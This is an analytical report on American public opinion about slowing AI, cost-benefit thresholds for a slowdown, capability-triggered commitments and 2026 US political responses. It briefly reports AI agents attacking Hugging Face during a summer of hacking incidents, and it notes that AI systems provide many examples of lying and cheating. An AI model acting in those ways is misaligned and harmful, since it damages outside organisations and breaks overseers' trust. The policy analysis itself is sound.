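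The survey is too small to detect most reactions to single events. Judging by Jones's comparison of men and women, individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the average of one month's 330 respondents has a margin of error of about 0.18 points. (Jones gives margins of about 0.05, which seem too narrow for that many people.) The difference between the month before an event and the month after would have a margin of about 0.25 points. To be detectable, an event would have to shift opinion by roughly half as much as it shifted over the whole two years.

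Support varies more between people than it has changed over time. Men averaged 1.34 and women 0.67, a gap wider than the two-year decline. Support was 0.2 points higher for each extra point on a ten-point scale of willingness to take risks, so a three-point difference on that scale went with a difference in support about as large as the drop from the survey's first month to its last. A person's general attitude to risk may influence their view of AI more than anything they read about it.

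These results predate the summer's hacking incidents, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The polls in the previous section cover that period and show no clear rise in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast.

### Data centres

Data centres give people a reason to object to AI that is unrelated to its capabilities. Jones asked respondents to explain their answers, and the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity grew by a factor of about six and a half each year, though from a low base. The survey doesn't record who lives near a data centre, so it can't show whether the rise came from local building projects or from people reading about them.

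Messages about AI's environmental effects can change people's views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans a positive or negative account of these effects, with no information about when AGI might arrive. The positive account reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI-enabled technology.

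Opposition to data centres may also reflect other worries about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, safety standards and job protections reduced support for a local ban, even though they would not save any water or power.

### Parties and trusted sources

In Jones's survey, Republicans' average support for AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in charge, but also mentions AI's commercialisation and its growing association with Elon Musk. The gap between the parties in national polls widened again in September 2026, when Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. Both times, opinion moved when the political situation changed, as one would expect if voters take cues from their parties. None of these surveys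 directly tested whether they do.

Many people have no party to follow on AI. Labow reports that in late September 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, while 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. If one party took a clear position on slowing AI, it might therefore persuade many of its own voters, and perhaps alienate some of the other party's voters who now agree with that position.

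Low public trust puts AI companies' warnings at a disadvantage. In Anthropic's survey of late 2025, 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. The public would therefore be more likely to believe a warning from METR than one from Amodei, although probably few people have heard of METR.

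Trust is also correlated with views on slowing AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI, or trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, and wanting a ban may itself lead people to distrust the companies.

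### Do short timelines create support for slowing AI?

Campaigners often assume that people would demand action if they knew how soon advanced AI might arrive. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this idea in an experiment with 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to read one of three texts in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" would replace workers in many professions. The texts gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060.

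Predictions with earlier dates did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a prediction, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found the distant date more believable. The result could also be due to chance, since a significant result in one group but not in the others doesn't show that the groups differ.

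The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a policy that half of them support, the difference between two groups would have to be nearly six percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The results make a shift of 10 or 15 points unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a shift of two or three, which would matter in a close vote.

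A more serious limitation is that the texts hardly changed respondents' own estimates of when jobs would disappear. The experiment therefore shows that reading a forecast doesn't create support for action, but it can't show what would happen if people believed the forecast. Menon and Zhang also asked about jobs rather than catastrophe, and did so in March 2024, when many people would have found it hard to take a date of 2026 seriously.

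Surveys from different years are consistent with the experiment. In a 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, the median American estimate was that AGI was two years away, and 63 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans. In 2026 the public's forecast for a much narrower milestone was 2037, yet a similar share of voters supported the Sanders–Casar bill. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but if timelines were the main cause of support for a slowdown, support should have been much lower in 2026.

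Beliefs about what AI will do to people may matter more than beliefs about when it will arrive. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining. The public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income, even though it tends to expect slower progress.

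### When experts disagree in public

Forecasters' dates for advanced AI are decades apart, and their estimates of the danger differ even more. A voter who notices this might decide not to worry until the experts agree. Another might think companies should wait, since even experts can't say whether AI is safe.

YouGov's 2023 experiment comes closest to testing how disagreement affects public views on AI. Support for a pause barely changed when people were shown the critics' reply as well as the technology leaders' fears. This suggests that hearing from both sides makes little difference, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed an effect of up to seven points. The reply also disagreed only weakly, since it stressed the benefits of AI research and did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Menon and Zhang did not test how the credibility of expert forecasts affected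 their readers.

Researchers have studied this question more thoroughly for climate change. In experiments, telling people how strongly climate scientists agree has generally made them somewhat more convinced of climate change and more worried about it, with weaker effects on the policies they support. This may not carry over to AI, because climate scientists agree on the main facts and there is no similar consensus about AGI timelines for campaigners to cite.

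On many questions about AI, the public is already more worried than the experts, whereas climate campaigners hope to raise public concern to the level of scientists' concern. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73 percent of AI experts and 23 percent of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs. For medical care, the shares are 84 and 44 percent. If Americans adopted the typical AI expert's view, they would probably worry less about AI's everyday effects.

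The public and AI experts are closer on the need for stronger oversight of AI than on whether it will turn out well. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which used surveys from 2024, found that both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would not go far enough.

### Expecting slow progress and wanting it slower

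Someone who says AI is moving "too fast" may still expect fairly slow progress. Suppose Carol expects AI to displace 2 percent of the workers in her town each year and thinks the town can find new work for only 1 percent. Dan expects AI to displace 5 percent in his town but thinks the town can find new work for 6 percent. Carol expects slower progress than Dan, but she is the one who wants AI to slow down. Her view would strengthen if she became convinced that the figure was 5 percent, or if the local college that retrains people closed.

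Many common objections to AI don't depend on how soon it advances. Parents who think chatbots are making their children lonely, for example, are objecting to models that already exist. Rainie and Anderson found that 69 percent of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 64 percent agreed that replacing humans in most tasks would undermine their sense of purpose. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center traced public apprehension to fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

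People can also want AI developed, but more slowly. A respondent to the daily survey could agree with "further development" and still prefer Amodei's pace to the current one. The survey never mentions a pause, though Jones infers from its positive average that AI's rapid development has not yet created a desire for one.

Support of this kind should be fairly stable. It doesn't collapse when a predicted date passes without AGI, and it doesn't depend on voters following the argument about METR's graphs. But a shorter forecast from the AI Futures Project is unlikely to increase it much.

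## How uncertain timelines bear on the case for slowing down

Telling people that advanced AI is close seems to do little to increase their support for a slowdown, but short timelines could still be a good reason for a government to slow AI. Whether they are depends on how much harm AI might do, how much of that harm a slowdown would prevent, and what downsides the slowdown would have. People debating a slowdown often skip these questions and argue about when advanced AI will arrive.

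### A threshold for acting

Slowing AI during some period is worth the cost if

p × r × L > C.

Here p is the chance that dangerous AI arrives during the period if nobody slows down, and L is the expected loss if it arrives. The slowdown causes a loss of C and prevents a share r of L, so the slowdown is worthwhile if p is higher than C ÷ (r × L).

Suppose a slowdown does 1 unit of harm and the expected loss is 100 units. The table shows how high p must be to justify the slowdown. It also gives the net benefit for people who put p at 20 and 50 percent, roughly the chances that Erdil and Kokotajlo gave to an intelligence explosion before 2029.

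| Share of the loss prevented (r) | Threshold for p | Net benefit at 20% | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| 0.03 | 33% | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −0.8 | −0.5 |

With these numbers, both people should support the slowdown if it prevents more than 5 percent of the loss, and neither should if it prevents less than 2 percent. Their different timelines lead to different policies only between those two values. Outside that range, they would do better to discuss whether the slowdown would work.

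L already accounts for the chance that the AI does no harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. L is then 100 for someone who thinks dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 for someone who thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. For the second person, a slowdown with r = 0.1 would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.1 units, even if the AI were certain to arrive next year.

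Disagreements about harm can be much larger than disagreements about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was more than 150 times the sceptics', partly because the two groups expected different rates of progress. By comparison, Erdil and Kokotajlo differ on timing by a factor of only about 2.5. People who disagree about harm as much as the institute's two groups could agree on timing and still disagree about what to do.

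### What the formula leaves out

People disagree about what to include in C, because slowing AI also delays any benefits it would bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people now alive, nearly all of whom will die within a century without it. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 when it didn't kill them, developing it would give them more years on average unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97 percent.

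The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of people today so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, so expected years of life can't be all that matters. The calculation also ignores future generations. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead*, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's paper considers, but he finds its support for acceleration abhorrent.

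A slowdown only delays superintelligence, so a fairer test is how many people would die because of a year's delay. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to save lives on balance. A delay that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth would meet that threshold for someone who puts the chance at 20 percent (a reduction of 2 points), but not for someone who puts it at 1 percent (a reduction of 0.1 points). Assuming that superintelligence would prevent all deaths immediately strongly favours speed, since new treatments take time to test and distribute.

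*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks. If so, company leaders thinking mainly of their own lifespans might go faster than is best for everyone else. Bostrom still supports some slowing down. In his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

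The value of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks extra time is useful now because current models are advanced enough to study. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that technical safety work accumulates whenever it is done, which would make an early slowdown useful too. But a slowdown that starts early may have to last longer. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that a pause makes sense under a wide range of timelines, so campaigners needn't change strategy with every new model. That is less convincing if dangerous AI is 25 years away. If each year of a pause did 1% as much harm as the AI would be expected to do on arrival, a 25-year pause would have to prevent at least a quarter of that expected harm to be worthwhile, even if the AI were certain to arrive.

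A slowdown prevents less of the loss if rivals keep going, which is why governments so often bring up China. If those rivals account for half the danger, a slowdown that would have prevented 6 percent of the loss if every developer took part prevents at most 3 percent, and less if the rivals use the time to take the lead.

A government may also do better to wait and learn. The person at 20 percent who thinks a slowdown would prevent 3 percent of the loss expects to lose 0.4 by slowing now. Suppose a year of research has a one in three chance of showing that the 20 percent should be 50 percent, and otherwise shows that it should be 5 percent. Slowing AI would bring a net benefit of 0.5 after the first result and would not be worthwhile after the second, so waiting is worth about 0.17 on average.

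This assumes that dangerous AI doesn't arrive during the year and that the government can still slow it afterwards. If the wait halved r, slowing AI would no longer be worthwhile even at 50 percent, so the research would come too late to help. Someone who opposes a slowdown today could therefore still want to pay for the ability to slow AI later. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls that option "extremely valuable".

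### Urgency and feasibility

Short timelines raise p but tend to lower r, because the measures that would prevent the most harm take the longest to prepare. Long timelines leave more time to prepare them but give politicians less reason to start.

Ada and Ben, the two forecasters whose median date for AGI is the end of 2034, illustrate how uncertain timelines affect policy. Suppose AGI is the danger, and a verified treaty takes three years to build and would be ready at the end of 2029. Suppose also that the treaty would prevent a tenth of the loss from AGI that arrives after that date.

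| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives before the treaty is ready | 23% | 5% |
| Chance that it arrives between then and the end of 2034 | 27% | 45% |
| Loss the treaty prevents by the end of 2034 (L = 100) | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Loss prevented by a weaker measure (r = 0.03) until the treaty is ready | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The treaty is worth more to Ben than to Ada, while a stopgap is worth about five times as much to Ada as to Ben. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 would see little use in the treaty and want something that can start within weeks. Embedding evaluators and ordering companies to use all their compute for customers might both be quick enough, but evaluators can't stop anything and a US order would not bind China.

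The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin that his median for transformative AI is 2038, but that he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recommends planning for the whole distribution instead of choosing between "short" and "long" timelines. That means hedging immediately against short timelines while also preparing for long ones, in which the world may look very different by the time AI transforms it. Some people could work on emergency measures while others work on a treaty. Mowshowitz similarly says that a good plan must work if superintelligence comes in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't.

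Some work, such as research on verification, should start before anyone has decided to slow down. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets. Eventually someone realised that they could saw the planes in half and leave them where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

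Forecasts can also affect how much time is left. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. They compare this with Moore's Law, a prediction about computer chips that became a target for the industry. A widely believed forecast of AGI in 2027 might lead a government to slow AI, or lead investors and rival governments to hurry. Pessimism about AI progress could reduce investment but also make governments complacent.

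Some preparations are useful whether timelines are short or long. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems and places for countries to coordinate. They contrast these with strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if timelines are short. But on the shortest timelines, even the preparations that are useful in every case might not be ready in time.

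### Should such uncertain numbers guide policy?

All of this assumes that someone can give p and L reasonable values. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can do so for human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they understand the physics. Extinction by AI has no close precedent, and nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and governance will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are guesses.

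A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. One thought experiment compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with another who is identical except for never giving a figure below 1 percent. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million can therefore look almost as accurate as someone who gets it right.

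In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. If a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk, it would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1.2 percentage points on the experts' estimates and by about 0.04 points on the superforecaster's. The rough test of lives saved requires a reduction of 0.7 points, so the experts' estimates support the delay and the superforecaster's counts against it. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other and still disagreed this much.

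Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to refuse to restrict AI development and instead choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. Past data don't favour either side. According to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current technology, not the future systems people fear. Allowing development to continue also exposes people to a risk that many of them reject. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof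 lies with those who want to restrict freedom. Governments usually accept that burden when they restrict speech, but they make drug companies prove that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Much of this dispute is about whether AI is more like speech or more like a new medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence about future ones, so their argument undermines estimates of L more than estimates of p. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who is consistently accurate. This helps with forecasts of milestones but not of extinction, which nobody can build up a record of predicting.

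*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes separating what the evidence supports from what it fails to rule out. Someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at a third. But only one side in six definitely has a star, a limit Lohn calls "Belief", and up to four could, a limit Lohn calls "Plausibility". The gap between them comes from ignorance about the three hidden sides.

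Two experts can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent on the basis of very different evidence. One may have solid evidence, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25 percent, while the other has almost none, with Belief at 0.1 percent and Plausibility at 99.7 percent. If a restriction is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent, the first expert's answer is a reason to adopt it, while the second's is mainly a reason to find out more. Lohn's method shows how little evidence the second expert has, but a government that can't wait for more still has to decide whether to adopt the restriction.

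In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) fears that science will produce that evidence too slowly. Cotra compares scientific norms to the rules of a court, which exclude some good evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can accept the conclusions. Svante Arrhenius first estimated global warming from carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus, and AI may advance too quickly for such a long wait. When METR tried to repeat its early 2025 trial of programmers with tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI, so they dropped out or changed what they worked on.

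Cotra still has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who worry about extinction do, and suspects that weaker standards of evidence would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to sensible AI laws. Cotra hopes researchers can reach a rough consensus quickly, because AI systems now provide so many examples of lying and cheating to study. METR's assessment at Anthropic six months later shows how hard this could be. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR admits readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" because of Anthropic's redactions.

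The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is advancing rapidly but doubts that superintelligence will soon transform the world. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that none of the reasons for this doubt is conclusive, so sceptics must allow that the other side might be right. The best reasons also concern only speed and scale. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly and change society more gradually, but they don't show that it will develop in a different direction.

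Williams thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. It does make ignoring the problem hard for a sceptic to justify, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend. Someone who agrees about the direction of the change but expects it to take 40 years has good reason to prepare and much less reason to slow AI now.

The dispute matters less for measures that cost little. If C were 0.01 instead of 1, a measure that prevented a tenth of the loss would be worthwhile at any p above 0.1 percent. People who disagree about almost everything else could support outside evaluators on that basis, and policies that help across a range of risk estimates also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. Expensive restrictions are harder to agree on, because the p needed to justify them is more likely to fall in the range where experts disagree.

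### Commitments triggered by capabilities

The threshold calculation helps explain why people with different timelines could sign a triggered commitment, a promise to slow down once AI reaches a named capability. In the earlier example with r = 0.03, the person who put p at 20 percent opposed an immediate slowdown. But if both people think the named capability would make dangerous AI almost certain, both will put p close to 1 once a model has it. Slowing down would then prevent a loss of about 3 and cause a loss of 1, so both can promise in advance to do it. If no model ever reaches the capability, the commitment never requires a slowdown.

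They still have to agree on L and r, and the capability has to be a good sign of danger. If only one in four models that reached it led to dangerous AI, the slowdown would prevent a loss of 0.75 on average, which is too little to justify it. With these numbers, the slowdown is worthwhile only if at least a third of the models that reach the capability lead to dangerous AI.

Sarma and colleagues think different policies need different signals. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses, provided governments have built the programmes in advance. But Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and spread rapidly among consumers, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Nobody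 had promised to act on those milestones, so we can't conclude from this that a binding commitment would fail. But it suggests that people find a milestone somewhat less alarming once AI has reached it.

Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress shows how people can dispute the measurement. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That would have met the threshold if the rule required only that a doubling be reasonably possible, but not if it used the best estimate or required strong evidence of a doubling. If an agreement specifies only "twice as fast", whoever does the measuring chooses which rule to apply.

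At present, AI companies usually judge for themselves how much AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said it seemed "plausible" that it had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both versions may have been honest, but a company that would have to slow down at two has a reason to report a lower number. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full evidence.

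AI may also cross a threshold before anyone notices. On 5 November, METR reported that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had plausibly passed an early warning threshold. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it could nearly have doubled again during that delay. Unreleased models are especially hard to track. METR had to date them by when most employees got access, and it didn't test them itself.

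The trigger for a slowdown therefore has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose it takes six months to notice that AI has reached a capability and another six to put a slowdown into effect. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so the trigger can be no higher than an eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every two months, the limit falls to a sixty-fourth. So faster progress requires a lower trigger, which is more likely to stop AI that would have been harmless.

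A test used to trigger a slowdown may stop being useful. When researchers introduced MMLU, a set of exam questions, in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so a trigger tied to MMLU would not distinguish one of these models from a much more capable successor.

New tests have problems too. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trigger based only on coding tasks might go off while AI still lacked the judgement to direct research, but one based on open-ended tasks would depend on human judges, who could disagree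 about whether a model had passed.

One compromise is for the trigger to start an urgent review instead of a slowdown. A mistaken measurement would then do much less harm, but the parties could spend the review repeating the arguments that the trigger was supposed to settle.

### The cost of false alarms

An unnecessary slowdown does harm that is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that favour large companies over start-ups, limits on defensive uses of AI and research that nobody pursues. It may also make people less willing to listen the next time someone calls for a slowdown.

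Suppose a voter thinks the people warning about AI are equally likely to be reliable or alarmist. Warnings from reliable people come true 60 percent of the time, and warnings from alarmists come true 10 percent of the time.

| Failed warnings so far | Chance that the warners are reliable | Chance that their next warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% |
| One | 31% | 25% |
| Two | 16% | 18% |

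If a slowdown would prevent 3 percent of the loss, the threshold is 33 percent, so this voter would support one after the first warning, but not after a second if the first was a false alarm. If it would prevent 10 percent, the voter would still support it after two false alarms. Lost trust therefore most reduces support for measures whose benefits only just outweigh their drawbacks.

Critics can already cite examples from AI. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics can also point to Kokotajlo's shift to later dates during 2025, and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called AGI "a decade away" that year. Sarma and colleagues regard such revisions as a healthy response to evidence, but someone who remembers only the original date may see the forecaster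 as a doomsday prophet postponing the date.

A missed date doesn't always mean the forecaster made a mistake. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 60 percent chance to events such as superhuman AI arriving in 2027, four in ten of those events should fail to happen. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027. If AI has automated most research by then but can't yet replace the best researchers, the forecasts will have failed, even though the danger may be greater than ever.

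A successful slowdown can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing software that couldn't handle the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the problem had been a hoax. If governments slow AI and no disaster follows, voters won't see what would have happened otherwise. They could still judge the decision by what researchers found during the extra time, such as a dangerous flaw in a model a company was about to release.

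## How politicians have responded to these views

By autumn 2026, American politicians had heard the heads of AI companies ask for a slower pace and seen polls in which most voters said AI was moving too fast. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and by early December Congress had passed no law that would slow frontier AI. The AI laws it had passed were much narrower. In August, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. A defence act from December 2025 also requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI models perform. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* includes this requirement among what it calls "very limited guardrails".

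### Trump's case against a slowdown

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that the government could add guardrails but didn't name any, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces".

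On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera report, he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" about global warming and Russia. He also rejected working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

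There is a coherent argument behind these remarks. Suppose the first country to build very advanced AI gains a military and economic advantage that others can't undo. If the United States is ahead and China would keep going, an American slowdown gives up that advantage without removing the danger, because China would build the same AI slightly later and its government would decide how to control it. Trump also said that winning would help address the risks, and the leading country does have more influence over how companies test and secure the most capable models.

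By the threshold described earlier, this makes a slowdown very harmful and not very effective. Someone who also thinks the warnings are exaggerated has little reason to slow AI, even if advanced AI is a year away.

The argument has support outside Trump's party. When New York paused construction of AI data centres in July, the Democratic senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings*).

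Trump's allies also question the motives of those giving the warnings. David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, had coordinated with nonprofit groups that favour government controls. Coxon denies this, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Even if he had coordinated with them, that would not change the danger itself, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already asked for the ability to slow down.

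### Does the China argument hold up?

Trump says the United States is leading China "by a lot". Most estimates are more modest. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, close to Scher and colleagues' figure of six months.

If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, a six-month lead would last a year and a two-year lead would last four. Both would probably last somewhat longer, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. A larger lead would therefore give Trump more room to slow down, so the smaller estimates support his conclusion better than his own description of the lead does.

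America's lead also depends on chip exports and laboratory security. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that whoever wins AI wins. Defenders of such sales reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Amodei wants to restrict chip exports and tighten laboratory security in order to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies" (quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). If those measures worked, safety and keeping the lead would conflict less than Trump suggests.

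The claim that the winner gains lasting power is most plausible if there is an intelligence explosion, in which a few months' lead could grow into an enormous one. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the trailing country will have many chances to catch up. But an intelligence explosion is also what worries Amodei and Christiano most. Trump could consistently believe that superintelligence would be both decisive and easy to control, but it is harder to believe both that AI will decide which country dominates the world and that people who call it dangerous are describing "things that won't happen".

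It is harder to judge whether China would slow down. At Davos in January 2025, the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes aren't under control. That July, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. But a month later it launched a programme to spread AI rapidly through its economy.

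None of these statements includes an offer to slow frontier AI. A country that is behind also has an obvious reason to favour rules that restrain the leader, so its friendly statements are weak evidence of what it would do. The best test would be to propose a slowdown that each side could verify, but Trump ruled out cooperation two days after the summit. Amodei thinks China is unlikely to join a global pause, though he says he would support a verifiable one that included China.

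### The June 2026 executive order

Although Trump opposes a slowdown, his administration has delayed the release of individual models. In June 2026 he issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

The administration's actions that summer looked less voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

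That description is reasonable, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days will probably ask for permission next time. But a formal licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. So outsiders can't tell what would lead the government to block a model or whether it treats companies equally.

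This system, like OpenAI's delay of Astra, could hold up a product without slowing research. The events of June show that a president can act within days, without a new law, when an administration decides that a model is a problem, but not that a president could stop the whole industry. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the federal government has any legal mechanism to mandate a slowdown or pause.

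### The bills in Congress

In mid-September senators were promoting three AI safety bills and negotiating a fourth.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch bill | Kennedy (Republican) | Make developers build in a way to shut their AI down, which the companies would control | Little or none |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced AI | Could delay some releases |
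| Negotiated Senate draft | Thune and Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make developers design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models | Could delay or stop releases |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, and ban superintelligence permanently | Would stop frontier development, at least for a time |

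John Kennedy asked for the least. He planned to seek unanimous consent for his bill, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them. His bill was still pending in December.

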